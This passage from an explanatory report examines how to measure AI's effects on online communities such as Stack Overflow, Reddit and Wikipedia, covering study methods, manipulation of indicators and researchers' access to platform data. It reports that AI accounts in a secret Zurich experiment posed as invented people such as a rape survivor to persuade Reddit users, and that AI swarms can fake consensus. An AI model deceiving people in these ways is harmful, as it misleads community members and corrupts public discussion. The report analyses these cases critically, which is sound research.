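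The method can't separate the effect of ChatGPT from that of anything else that changed at about the same time, such as Stack Overflow's ban on answers written with ChatGPT, which came within a week of its release. KIberblick reports that many programmers instead blame the site's culture of closing questions quickly and speaking harshly to beginners. That culture could explain the slow decline before 2022, but it explains the loss of 99 per cent of the remaining questions in under four years much less convincingly, unless the site suddenly became far more hostile.

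Differences in decline between topics can also be evidence of AI's effect. Gordon Burtch and colleagues, in a column for Communications of the ACM, estimate that ChatGPT had reduced daily visits to Stack Overflow by about 12 per cent by late March 2023. The number of questions fell more for widely used languages such as Python, which had plenty of public text available to train ChatGPT, than for proprietary technologies, which had less. A general dislike of the site's moderators would not obviously reduce questions more in some topics than in others.

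A community can receive fewer questions without losing epistemic health. Stack Overflow's head of community, quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), says that predictions of the site's death confuse "a change in how people access knowledge" with the disappearance of that knowledge. The old answers are still there, but Burtch and colleagues found that the quality of new answers had fallen along with participation.

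### Why Reddit looks different

*Difference-in-differences* is a stronger method because it adds a comparison group. Suppose questions in a legal forum fall from 1,000 to 800 a month after ChatGPT's release, while posts in a knitting forum fall from 500 to 450. The knitting forum shows what might have happened without ChatGPT, so only the extra decline counts. With $A$ for the affected forum and $C$ for the comparison, the estimate is

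$$\delta = \ln\frac{y_{A,\text{after}}}{y_{A,\text{before}}} - \ln\frac{y_{C,\text{after}}}{y_{C,\text{before}}}$$

Here $\delta$ is −0.118, which means that the legal forum has 11 per cent fewer questions than it would have had if its count had changed in the same proportion as the knitting forum's. Anything that affects both forums equally, such as an outage or a holiday, cancels out. The result is wrong if the two forums' question counts were already following different trends.

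Ibrahim and Zaki used this method on 26 subreddits where people ask for practical advice, such as r/legaladvice and r/techsupport, and 90 about hobbies, such as r/knitting and r/houseplants. They compared December 2022 to May 2023 with the same months a year earlier. Posts in the advice subreddits rose by 5.1 per cent relative to the hobby ones. The 95 per cent confidence interval extends down to a fall of 3.4 per cent, so there may have been no relative rise.

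Their best idea was to repeat the calculation for 66 earlier dates, when ChatGPT could have had no effect. For the advice subreddits, these placebo estimates averaged close to zero, which suggests that the comparison was fair. Six subreddits where people ask questions out of curiosity, such as r/explainlikeimfive, had been shrinking relative to the hobby subreddits for years before ChatGPT's release. After the release, their posts fell by a statistically significant 18 per cent on the same measure, but the placebo dates also gave an average fall of 18 per cent, so the decline is not strong evidence that people switched to chatbots.

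Ibrahim and Zaki think drift of this kind could explain why earlier studies disagree. They list estimated declines of 25 and 14 per cent for Stack Overflow and 8.3 per cent for Reddit advice communities, along with two studies that found no decline on Reddit. The 25 per cent estimate comes from comparing Stack Overflow with other websites, so it includes the effects of any other problems specific to Stack Overflow.

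Events on the platform can also be mistaken for effects of AI. In June 2023 many subreddits restricted posting in protest at Reddit's new charges for access to its data. That summer, the number of posts in the advice subreddits relative to the hobby ones was about 40 per cent higher than before ChatGPT. A study that compared the summers of 2022 and 2023 might have reported a large rise in advice-seeking. Ibrahim and Zaki ended their main comparison in May 2023 to avoid this problem.

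Post counts could also hold steady because AI posts replaced human ones. In the advice subreddits, a fall of 8.3 per cent in human posts could go undetected only if the AI-written share of posts grew about 5 percentage points more than in the hobby subreddits. To check, Ibrahim and Zaki compared how each group's average AI-detector score changed between 2021–22 and 2024–25, without labelling individual posts. If a detector scores one group's writing too high by the same amount in both periods, the error cancels out. They found extra growth of 2 to 3 points, but the uncertainty around some versions of this estimate extends above 5 points, so hidden replacement is unlikely but possible. They found no extra growth in AI-written comments, though this result covers only models whose comments the detectors can recognise.

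The main comparison covers only the first six months after ChatGPT's release, when far fewer people used it. A longer comparison, up to late 2025, shows a rise of 24 per cent in the advice subreddits. In the meantime, however, Google signed a licensing deal with Reddit and began showing AI summaries in its search results, and either could have changed how many people reached Reddit. The hobby subreddits may also have lost questions to chatbots, since someone with a dying houseplant can ask ChatGPT about it. If both groups lost questions at the same rate, the method would show no effect.

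Even so, Reddit's advice communities didn't collapse as Stack Overflow did. Burtch and colleagues found the same contrast among programmers, with almost no decline in Reddit communities on the same technologies. They think Reddit's more social character protected it. Ibrahim and Zaki suggest that Stack Overflow's strict rules may push people with borderline questions towards chatbots. Neither explanation has been properly tested. Because the sites differ this much, a decline on one can't be used to estimate the decline on another.

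### A model of people, AI and a shared archive

Nettasinghe and Zhao (2026), in *Dynamics of Human-AI Collective Knowledge on the Web*, take a different approach and write down how the damage might happen. Their model follows the size and quality of an archive such as Wikipedia, the skill of the people who write it, the skill of the AI systems that learn from it, and how often people consult those systems. The size $K$ changes according to

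$$\frac{dK}{dt} = \alpha_H H + \alpha_A\, Q\, g - \delta K$$

where $H$ is human skill, $Q$ is the number of questions people put to AI, and $g$ is the share of AI content that the archive's moderators let in. The last term covers material that goes out of date.

In one simulation, a moderate amount of AI speeds up an archive's growth and slightly lowers its quality, provided people write most of the archive and learn mainly from it. The archive deteriorates if AI writes most of it and people learn mainly from AI. Poor content makes both people and AI less skilled, less skilled people ask AI more questions, and the answers add more poor content. Another simulation with stricter moderation avoids this collapse, but people also contribute at five times the rate in that run, so it doesn't show what moderation would achieve alone.

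Nettasinghe and Zhao also fitted the equation to Wikipedia for the 33 months before and after ChatGPT's release. The coefficient for AI contributions, $\alpha_A$, rose from almost zero to 0.96, and the one for human contributions, $\alpha_H$, fell from 0.70 to 0.22. They interpret this as a shift from human to AI content, but they used no data on AI text. They used the number of active editors for $H$ and page views for $Q$, so the result means that after the release, the number of new pages followed page views more closely and the number of editors less closely. Many things other than AI could cause that. The model is more useful as a list of things to measure, such as whether editors' skill falls after the archive's quality does, than as evidence of what has happened to Wikipedia.

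### Experiments

The surest way to establish cause is to decide at random where AI takes part. The most notorious attempt was on r/changemyview, a subreddit where people post an opinion and award a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind. For about four months in 2024 and 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts there that posted more than 1,700 comments, some while posing as invented people such as a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor. The moderators, whose rules forbade undisclosed AI, disclosed the experiment in April 2025. Users were furious, Reddit threatened legal action, and the researchers decided not to publish.

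According to their draft paper, the AI comments earned deltas at three to six times the rate of human comments, and no user said they suspected that AI had written them. The comparison with people is weaker than it sounds because the researchers randomly assigned posts to different kinds of AI comment, for instance with or without guesses about the reader's age, sex and politics, but not to AI or human commenters. People choose which posts to answer, and many write only a line or two.

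A delta also shows that someone changed their mind, whether or not the new opinion is better supported. If deltas became more common on r/changemyview, an observer might conclude that members had become more open to argument, when a few accounts had instead become more persuasive. The experiment shows that AI accounts can take part in a real community for months without members noticing, but not whether they made the community's reasoning worse.

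Researchers can also run experiments with consenting participants. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media* (2025), Møller, Romero and colleagues put 680 Americans into online discussion groups of five. They randomly gave each group either no AI or one of four tools: a chat assistant, suggested conversation starters, feedback on draft comments, or suggested replies. Some of the tools led people to write more, but participants found the discussions less authentic and lower in quality. Like the experiments by Vuk and colleagues, in which a bot broadened the range of arguments, this one involved strangers in short discussions. It can't show what happens to a community after two years, when members know each other and the most knowledgeable may have left.

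Spillover is also a problem for experiments in real communities. If members become suspicious after reading AI comments in one thread, they may behave differently in threads without any, and a comparison between the threads will miss part of the effect. To avoid this, the researcher has to randomly assign whole communities, so an experiment on 10 communities has only 10 independent units, even if their members write a million comments.

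### Bans on AI content

Community bans on AI content are close to experiments, and they do not require anyone to deceive the members. Boran (2026), in *Forget AI slop. We're entering our generative smog era*, reports that r/programming temporarily banned all content related to language models in April 2026 because its moderators thought discussion had got worse and posts had become more repetitive. A temporary ban is especially useful because, if AI affects a community, the community should change when the ban begins and change back when it ends.

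No one seems to have measured how r/programming changed after its ban, and the results would be hard to interpret because the ban covered posts about language models as well as posts by them. If discussion improved, that may just be because members were tired of the subject. The range of topics would shrink by definition, and so would any diversity measure based on how far apart posts are in meaning.

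Timing is another difficulty, because moderators usually act when things are at their worst. Suppose the share of comments that get no reply varies between 30 and 50 per cent from month to month, and the moderators introduce a ban after a month at 50. The next month will probably be better whether or not the ban works. It would help to compare the subreddit with similar ones that had an equally bad month but no ban, and to test placebo dates of the kind Ibrahim and Zaki used.

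A ban may also fail to remove AI. Moderators deciding which posts to delete make the same mistakes as detectors and the members of r/RealOrAI. Some people will stop posting AI text, others will hide it better, and a few human members may leave after a false accusation. A researcher would first have to use the corrected detector estimate to check whether the ban reduced AI participation, because the flagged share might fall only because people hid AI text better.

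Moderators could solve the timing problem by randomly assigning start dates. If 20 subreddits wanted an AI ban, they could draw lots so that 10 started in January and the other 10 in July. For six months, the second group would show what happens without a ban, and every subreddit would still get one. Before the draw, the moderators and researchers would need to choose outcomes that a ban doesn't change automatically, such as how long errors on a list compiled by outsiders remain uncorrected and how often members reverse decisions without new evidence.

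## How easily can the indicators be manipulated?

If 20 subreddits drew lots to decide when each would start an AI ban, a company with AI accounts in those subreddits might try to manipulate the indicators to make the ban look useless. Moderators who had campaigned for the ban might try to make it look successful. Some indicators would be much easier to manipulate than others.

Outsiders who manipulate a forum usually want to fake agreement, for example by making it look as if everybody thinks a supplement works or dislikes a candidate. Few of them care about the forum's reciprocity or diversity, but their fake votes and replies change those indicators anyway.

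Platforms and moderators have a different motive, because other people may judge them by the indicator. As Goodhart's law suggests, this gives them a reason to improve the number directly, which they can do without fake accounts. In the forum where 200 of 500 arrows had a counterpart, moderators could raise reciprocity from 0.40 to 0.50 by deleting the comments behind 100 one-way arrows. Moderators routinely delete comments, and they made more than 52 per cent of all removals of posts and comments on Reddit in the second half of 2025, according to The Star's *Reddit is cracking down on AI marketing slop with its own AI* (2026). Most of those removals were presumably justified, but a researcher who sees only the remaining comments can't distinguish a clean-up from a change in how people talk.

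AI accounts can also shift an indicator without anyone intending it. Moltbook's agents, for example, were not trying to lower reciprocity. Di Ciocco and colleagues also found that over six months, posts on Moltbook moved further from the topics their communities were named after, while Reddit's stayed fairly stable. Hou and Ji warn that the usual interpretations of reciprocity and clustering may not carry over from human networks to networks of AI agents. Software that looks for malicious campaigns would not detect these unintended shifts, because they don't come from a campaign.

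### Fabricated consensus

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes the most worrying kind of deliberate manipulation. A *swarm* is a set of AI agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared goal while varying what they write, and adapt to people's responses with little human supervision. It can make a claim seem popular in several communities at once, including communities that normally disagree.

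A swarm also makes a crowd's opinions less independent, and Schroeder and colleagues stress that a crowd's accuracy depends on that independence. Forty accounts run by one operator should count as about one independent person, but readers will count 40. Some readers will then change their minds and repeat the claim, which adds real people to the false consensus.

Schroeder and colleagues present the harms as conditional, and the historical evidence is mixed. They cite research on the Russian Internet Research Agency's 2016 Twitter campaign, in which 1 per cent of users saw 70 per cent of the content and the researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. People ran that campaign by hand, and Schroeder and colleagues argue that AI removes the limits on cost and speed. Their argument is plausible, but it is a prediction about what AI swarms will achieve.

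A small operation may persuade individuals without moving an indicator. In the secret experiment on r/changemyview, the researchers said they tried to launch 34 accounts and that 21 had their posts hidden within two weeks. The other 13 together made about 10 to 15 posts a day, in a subreddit that averaged 7,000. That is about 0.2 per cent, far too little to change most of the subreddit's averages.

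Schroeder and colleagues propose that platforms detect swarms by monitoring coordination instead of content. Software would look for accounts whose behaviour is too similar to be independent, and nobody would have to decide whether their claims were true. This is sensible for a community whose purpose is to work out what is true, because a monitor that deleted "false" posts would settle the question in advance.

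Schroeder and colleagues have several doubts about their own proposal. Genuine grassroots campaigns also produce sudden bursts of similar activity, and manipulators will learn to imitate them. Governments could turn badly designed rules against platforms they dislike. Platforms themselves may not look very hard for manipulation, because fake accounts inflate the engagement figures that bring in revenue. Schroeder and colleagues therefore hope to make manipulation more expensive and easier to discover, not to stop it altogether.

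Similar posts are also weaker evidence of coordination than they used to be. Fifty people who have never been in contact may post nearly the same answer because they all asked the same chatbot about a filter.

### Fake votes and planted posts

Reddit said in July 2026 that it was removing almost 2 million inauthentic votes a day, according to Social Media Today. Its automated systems also caught 25,000 "spammy" posts and comments a day in the first quarter of the year. Reddit attributed the increase in spam caught mainly to better tools. These figures are Reddit's own and leave out whatever the tools missed. It is also impossible to calculate what share of votes was fake without the total number of votes.

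Many of the planted posts are aimed at chatbots. ChatGPT and Google's Gemini draw on Reddit for their answers, so if a company praises its own product in a subreddit, a chatbot may later repeat the praise as the opinion of ordinary users. *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the moderators of r/biohackers banned new posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy for this reason. The ban also stops honest members from starting posts on these two popular subjects. This would probably lower any measure of topic diversity, so a defence against manipulation can also distort an indicator.

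Some marketers become moderators themselves. Shanzila Ahmed, whose company helps brands get mentioned by chatbots, said in the Bloomberg article carried by The Star that some of her customers had succeeded by creating their own subreddits. A brand that moderates a subreddit can delete objections as well as plant praise, which would make the subreddit appear to reach agreement quickly and rarely reverse it.

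Fake votes can also change how real people vote. *Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces* (2015) describes an experiment in which researchers gave randomly chosen Reddit posts a single upvote or downvote. On average, the upvote raised a post's later score and the downvote lowered it. The researchers estimated that only 0.25 per cent of Reddit's daily visitors voted on what they viewed, so a few fake votes could have a large influence. A human-only series would exclude the fake votes but still include the real votes they influenced.

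Digg, a site where users vote on links, cut its staff in March 2026, little more than a year after announcing its comeback. It had faced a surge of AI bots and banned tens of thousands of accounts. Slashdot's *Digg Relaunch Fails* (2026) quotes Digg's statement that a site whose votes and comments can't be trusted has "lost the foundation a community platform is built on". But bots may not have been the main cause of the cuts. Reuters' *Digg cuts jobs after facing AI bot surge* (2026) reports that the company had also failed to find a market against established rivals.

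### How few accounts can hide a decline

Many indicators are averages, and a small group with extreme scores can move an average a long way. Let $h$ be the average score of the human members, $a$ the average score of the artificial accounts, and $s$ the artificial accounts' share of the total. The published figure is

$$m = (1-s)\,h + s\,a, \qquad \text{so} \qquad s = \frac{m-h}{a-h}$$

If the human average falls from 0.40 to 0.30 and the artificial accounts score 0.90, they must make up $0.10/0.60$, or about 17 per cent, of all accounts to keep the published figure at 0.40. In a forum with 100 human members, that is 20 artificial accounts.

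Artificial accounts can hide a slow decline without anyone planning it. If human scores fell by 0.02 a year for five years, artificial accounts would hide the whole decline if their share grew by 3 to 4 percentage points a year. Visokay and colleagues estimated that AI text was spreading across web pages about twice that fast, though the share of artificial accounts on a forum may grow at a different rate.

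The choice of average also matters. If the indicator averages over posts instead of accounts, and each artificial account posts five times as often as a person, four artificial accounts have the same effect as 20. A median is harder to move. If the human scores follow a bell curve around 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.15, adding 20 accounts at the top raises the median only to about 0.34, so most of the decline would still be visible. But a median doesn't work for every indicator. For reciprocity, for example, each arrow either has a counterpart or doesn't, so there is no middle value to take.

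Fake accounts are cheap to verify in most countries. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* presents an index of what sellers charge to verify one by text message. In the year to July 2025, the average was $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards are expensive and buyers have to show photo identification. Verifying 20 accounts would therefore cost about $5 in the United States and $99 in Japan, not counting the cost of running them. But when the researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, one large provider's service worked only 21 per cent of the time, and another's more than 90 per cent.

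### What it takes to move each indicator

The table applies the same reasoning to the forum of 100 people. The last column shows whether a human-only series would reveal the distortion, assuming someone can identify the artificial accounts.

| Indicator | What is enough to mislead | Would a human-only series help? |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity | 12 accounts that reply only to one another can hide a fall from 0.40 to 0.22 | Yes |
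| Viewpoint diversity | 21 accounts that take minority positions can hide a fall from 2.2 to 1.7 effective viewpoints | Yes, unless members post chatbots' lists of views as their own |
| Polarisation | 10 accounts that talk to both camps can lower modularity from 0.30 to 0.20 | Yes for positions and contact, but not for hostility, since chatbots can soften members' own posts |
| Consensus speed | 8 accounts can turn a split of 8 to 4 into 80 per cent agreement | Partly, because members may follow the false majority |
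| Correction time, if the community lists the errors | An administrator who decides what counts as an error | No |
| Correction time, if outsiders list the errors | Somebody has to correct the errors, or at least those on the list | Hardly needed |

Consensus speed is the easiest indicator to manipulate because each question involves few people. Someone who wants to manipulate it on a single question needs eight accounts, however large the forum is. Reciprocity and diversity cover the whole forum, so manipulating them takes more accounts as membership grows.

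Correction time, measured on an outside list of errors, is the hardest indicator to manipulate, since the simplest way to improve it is to correct errors. A poor definition of a correction would still make manipulation easy. If an error counts as corrected once an accurate reply has more votes than the mistaken post, a reply trailing 9 to 12 needs only four fake votes. Checking the text of a Wikipedia article is safer than counting votes.

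Requiring agreement between opponents makes an indicator harder to manipulate but does not protect it adequately. On Community Notes, X's system for adding corrections to misleading posts, a note appears only if people who usually disagree both rate it as helpful. In *Gaming Consensus*, Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) tested the core of the scoring formula on past data. Fewer than 10 coordinated ratings per note could have lifted up to 10.7 per cent of notes with below-median scores over the publication threshold. They estimated the cost at about $30 per note, nearly all of it for accounts. The calculation left out the live system's other safeguards, so the real cost is probably higher, especially for manipulating many notes.

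### Defences and their costs

The human-only series deals well with several rows of the table, but detector errors will exclude some people and keep some AI accounts. It also doesn't correct for moderators who delete inconvenient comments. And it requires a list of the accounts believed to be artificial. Publishing that list would expose people misclassified as artificial, but outsiders couldn't check the series without it.

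Another option is to give more weight to accounts with a long history. This would remove much of the unintended distortion on a site like Moltbook, where Di Ciocco and colleagues found that most accounts were active for only a short time. It is less effective against manipulators who wait for their accounts to age. Suppose accounts less than a year old get a quarter of the weight of older ones, and 40 of the forum's 100 people are new at any time. While new, the 20 artificial accounts would raise the average only from 0.30 to 0.34. A year later they would have full weight while the new people still had a quarter, and the average would be 0.43, higher than with no weighting.

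A long history doesn't prove that an account is independent. In *Does Reddit have an astroturfing problem?*, Vijeh analysed 51,129 comments from six subreddits about knives. In threads where people asked what to buy, 5 per cent of the accounts made 31 per cent of the mentions of one brand, when 8 per cent would be expected by chance. Yet those accounts were typically 4.5 years old and active in 66 subreddits, like those in a comparison group. Their histories are therefore not enough to tell whether they belong to enthusiasts or paid promoters.

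Weighting accounts by how often they agreed with past decisions can favour manipulators who have already influenced those decisions. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, simulated the system with some raters who deliberately marked down helpful notes. A filter that removed raters who often disagreed with the consensus worked well while the bad raters were few. Once they made up about 12 per cent of all raters, they shifted the consensus, the filter stopped removing them, and the system published no helpful notes. On the Croatian Wikipedia, a group of established accounts had captured the edition, so weighting accounts by seniority or past agreement would have given that group more influence.

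A community could also keep its indicators secret, so that nobody knows what to manipulate. Reddit once hid its exact vote counts in a similar way. *Popularity and Quality in Social News Aggregators* (2015) explains that the site blurred its counts of upvotes and downvotes but kept the difference between them accurate. A post with 60 upvotes and 40 downvotes might have appeared with 160 and 140. Its score would still have been 20, but its share of upvotes would have looked like 53 per cent instead of 60, and a researcher would have thought readers were more divided than they were. Reddit ended the practice in June 2014.

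The public can't check an indicator that is kept secret. A platform could change its definition after a bad year, or drop it, without anyone noticing. However, the code and ratings that X publishes for Community Notes, which made the work of Selvam and colleagues possible, would also help an attacker. A reasonable compromise is to publish the method in advance but keep the sampled questions, errors or accounts secret until the year's results are out. Outsiders could then check the calculation, though the researchers would need a new sample every year.

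Random checks are the most promising defence because manipulators can't choose who takes part. X now also scores each note using only ratings it requested from contributors, and it withholds the note if the two scores differ too much. Selvam and colleagues estimate that if only 1 per cent of accounts could be chosen for each note, an attacker would need about 100 times as many accounts.

A forum could check its indicators against a random sample of members it has verified as human. Suppose it publishes the share of members who cite a source, and that share appears steady at 40 per cent. If the share is 30 per cent in a sample of 200 verified members, with a margin of error of about 6 points, artificial accounts are probably hiding a decline. But refusals could bias the sample. If half of those invited refuse, and 20 per cent of those who refuse cite a source compared with 40 per cent of those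 who agree, the sample will give 40 per cent when the true figure for people is 30.

According to Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown*, Reddit currently asks only accounts that look automated to prove that a person is behind them, for example with a passkey or a face scan on the user's own device. The results can't replace a random sample because they miss artificial accounts that don't look suspicious.

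Slashdot's *Reddit Takes On Bots With 'Human Verification' Requirements* (2026) quotes Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, as wanting to "confirm there is a person behind the account, not who that person is". That protects privacy better than collecting identity documents, which some countries' age-verification laws may require. Schroeder and colleagues point out that millions of people have no such documents, biometric checks create privacy risks, and whistleblowers and dissidents may need anonymity to speak safely. Criminals can also hijack verified accounts, and a verified person can still post a chatbot's text.

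A forum could privately survey members about which answer they believe and why, and fake votes would not directly change the replies. But Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI respondent that gave coherent, plausible answers and got past checks designed to catch it. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) reply that Westwood and others overstate the danger and confuse separate risks. One of them works for Prolific, a company that recruits survey participants, but they fairly distinguish what AI can do from what it is doing in actual surveys.

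A survey is much easier to manipulate if it is posted in a forum as an open link than if randomly chosen members are personally invited to take it. To see whether AI had affected the answers, researchers could interview a few dozen of those members by video and compare their answers with the survey responses. That would be expensive, and members who use the forum because it is anonymous would be the most likely to refuse.

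## Who can get the data, and for how long?

A researcher needs a list of a forum's members to interview a random sample of them. Reddit doesn't publish one, and even moderators can't see who subscribes to their subreddit. Most indicators require less data, but someone still has to collect the same records in the same way for years. The table shows what the indicators require and what outsiders could see in late 2026.

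| Data | Mainly needed for | Wikipedia | Reddit | X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply links | Reciprocity, contact between camps | Public, on discussion pages | Users and software with a login | Paying customers and approved researchers |
| Full text | Viewpoint diversity, positions, hostility | Public | As above | As above |
| Timestamps | Consensus speed, correction time | Public | As above | As above |
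| Votes | Consensus speed, endorsement between camps | Public and signed, in written discussions | Totals only | Totals only, except ratings of Community Notes |
| Deleted posts | Reversals, checks on moderators | Old wording is public, but only administrators see deleted pages | The subreddit's moderators | Nobody, unless they saved a copy |
| Account signals, such as IP addresses | Human-only series | A few trusted "checkusers" | Company only | Company only |
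| Exposure (who saw what) | Whether corrections reach people | Total page views | Company only | Total views per post |

The gaps in the table affect the human-only series most. The best evidence that one operator runs 40 accounts is in the account signals, which outsiders can't see, so they have to guess from what the accounts post.

### Archives that closed

Wikipedia is the best place to start a long series. Anyone can download nearly every saved version of every article, with its author and time, so a researcher who invents an indicator in 2030 will be able to compute it for 2010. The main gap is in account signals, which the Wikimedia Foundation keeps for only about three months, so nobody can use them to look for fake accounts in an earlier year.

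Reddit used to be almost as easy to study. Its own interface lists only about the latest 1,000 posts in a subreddit, but Pushshift, an archive Jason Baumgartner started in 2015, copied posts and comments soon after they appeared and gave researchers the whole collection. In April 2023, as Fortune (2023) reported, Reddit announced that it would charge large companies for its data and stop them from freely training chatbots on it. The next month it cut off Pushshift's access. Pushshift later came back, but only for moderators whom Reddit approves. Volunteers have shared the old files and collected newer posts themselves, but they have no agreement with Reddit and could stop at any time.

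Reddit restricted access further in 2026. On 28 May it told moderators that it would close the addresses from which anyone could download a page's data without logging in, because people could use them to scrape the site "without accountability". Requests began to fail within days. Then, according to *Old Reddit Now Requires Logging In* (2026), the company announced that the older version of its website would also require a login, to help control automated access. AI companies' demand for Reddit's text has therefore made it harder for researchers to study how AI affects the site.

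Academics have an official route, Reddit for Researchers, which Reddit announced in 2024 with OpenMined. OpenMined is a non-profit whose software lets people analyse data without receiving a copy. This protects members' privacy and would be enough to compute reciprocity. But without a copy, researchers can't correct a mistake or try a new definition after their access ends.

X withdrew its free interface for academics in 2023 (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*), after which comparable access cost at least $5,000 a month, or $600,000 for a 10-year series. In 2024, Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used tool for following public posts.

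Researchers mostly can't get data from private groups. If a subreddit's most knowledgeable members move to a private server on the chat service Discord, the subreddit will probably correct errors more slowly. Those members may be reasoning as well as ever, but researchers can't observe them there.

### A legal right to data

Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act gives researchers a right to some of this data from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission's list of these services includes Wikipedia and X. On 31 August 2026 the Commission added Reddit, which has 57.2 million monthly users in the EU. Reddit has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties for listed services, according to the European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*. Stack Overflow and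 most small forums about a hobby or an illness are not on the list.

Researchers apply to the platform for data that anyone can see on the site. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure and ask for no more than they need. The Commission confirmed in a decision that they don't have to work at a university or live in the EU (Marsh and Seiling, 2026, *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*). They may also scrape the site without asking first, but the platform may block them until they show that they qualify.

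The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) set out a much longer procedure for internal data. Applicants must also belong to a research organisation and promise to publish their results free of charge. They apply to a national regulator, the Digital Services Coordinator, either in their own country or in the country where the platform has its EU base. The coordinator in the platform's country always decides, so Dutch officials will decide on applications for Reddit data. The deciding coordinator normally has 80 working days. If it approves the application, it sends the platform a "reasoned request" that specifies the data and how the researchers will access it.

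The platform can then ask for changes, for example because the data doesn't exist, and can propose mediation. The longest wait is 175 working days, or close to nine months, according to an analysis on Tech Policy Press, though a coordinator can extend its own deadline if it gives reasons.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), which sets out the detailed rules, lists relationship networks, records of what individual users saw, and archives of moderated posts among the data that researchers can request. These data would fill several of the gaps in the table. But every reasoned request must state an end date for access. If a researcher had to renew access every year and 90 per cent of renewals succeeded, the chance of completing a 10-year series without a gap would be only about 39 per cent.

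Researchers can use either route only to study "systemic risks" in the EU, which include harm to elections, civic discourse and public health. A study of AI accounts that promote supplements in a health subreddit would probably qualify, but a study of whether programmers settle questions too quickly might not. The Commission does interpret this requirement broadly. For example, it rejected X's argument that researchers had to study the platform's design instead of what people do on it.

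### Researchers' experience so far

X approved no applications in the first five months after the rule on public data took effect, according to Marsh and Seiling. In May 2024 it accepted 4.7 per cent. The European Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, including €40 million for obstructing researchers. On 15 July 2026 it accepted the company's plan to comply. The Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026) lists X's promises: free access for eligible researchers, faster screening, and an end to the contractual ban on scraping public data. X has six months to carry them out. The board of national regulators had judged the plan insufficient, mainly because of its audit provisions.

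The Commission also examined how long access to X's data lasted, the only point on which it did not find a breach. That point may be the most important one for a yearly series. Samuel (2026) argues in *X's Data Access Remedies* that the changes are a win for researchers only if they last.

Internal data has been harder still to get. The coordinators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026 (European Commission, 2026, *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*). In September, Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, told a conference that the coordinators had not yet approved any (Bruns, 2026, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*).

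In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe how they were refused TikTok data for a study of paid political content in Romania's 2024 presidential election. They applied on the day the portal opened, and the Irish regulator rejected them almost four months later on five of seven criteria. It found that they had not proved they were researchers, though they worked full time at two Dutch universities, because their documents were not in an official language of the Irish authority. They advise applicants to treat the application as a legal procedure and to involve their university's lawyers and security staff from the start. They also warn that other researchers may be unable to check results based on data that nobody else can see, which is a problem for anyone who wants to publish an indicator that the public can trust.

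Platforms and researchers also disagree about what counts as "data", which neither the Act nor the detailed rules define. Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, studied platforms' comments on the draft rules and the catalogues of data they later published. Booking.com and Amazon argued that the word should cover only raw quantitative datasets. Under that reading, a researcher might get the number of comments that moderators removed but not the internal guidelines the moderators followed. Meta insisted that platforms should not have to create data they don't already have. This is more reasonable, since creating new records could be expensive, but a platform could then avoid a researcher's question by not keeping the data needed to answer it.

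The meaning of "publicly accessible" is just as contested. Bekavac and Palmieri (2026) report in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* that Meta has changed its definition three times since launching its research tool. They used test accounts during the 2024 American and 2025 German elections to record what Instagram and TikTok showed users, then looked for the same posts in the companies' research tools. Instagram's minimum follower count alone excluded 49 per cent of the posts. TikTok's tool provided 32 of the 186 pieces of information that the website sends to a user's browser. The information missing from the two tools included labels for AI-made content, which anyone building a human-only series would want.

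### False trends from missing posts

Deleted posts can create a trend where none exists. Suppose a forum's true reciprocity is 0.40 every year, and each arrow in its reply network rests on a single comment. A researcher downloads all the comments from 2022 to 2026 in December 2026, when people have had longer to delete the older ones. If a share $q$ of the comments survives and the deletions are random, a share $q$ of the arrows survives too. But an arrow keeps its counterpart only if both comments survive, so measured reciprocity is

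$$r_{\text{measured}} = \frac{q^2 L^{\leftrightarrow}}{q\,L} = q\,r$$

| Year of comments | Missing by December 2026 | True reciprocity | Measured reciprocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 30% | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| 2023 | 25% | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 2024 | 20% | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| 2025 | 10% | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| 2026 | 5% | 0.40 | 0.38 |

Reciprocity seems to have risen by more than a third in four years. Substantial data losses are realistic on some platforms. In Bekavac and Palmieri's audit, between 17.7 and 23.3 per cent of TikTok posts became inaccessible within weeks, and political posts disappeared about twice as often.

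Dividing by $q$ would correct the figures in the table, but real deletions are rarely random. If whole accounts disappear along with all their arrows, mutual pairs lose both arrows together and reciprocity stays near 0.40. Dividing by $q$ would then create a false trend in the other direction.

Deletions can also make AI participation appear to rise. Suppose AI writes 10 per cent of a forum's posts every year, and that the platform finds and removes 60 per cent of the AI posts within two years, while 5 per cent of the human posts also disappear. A researcher who then downloads all the remaining posts will find that AI wrote 4.5 per cent of the older ones and almost 10 per cent of the newest. The AI share will seem to have more than doubled because the platform hasn't had time to clean up the latest year.

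As with Stack Overflow's question counts, the remedy is to collect posts after the same delay every year, say one month, and to keep the copies. Rechecking a sample of old posts each year would also show how many have disappeared and which kinds disappear fastest.

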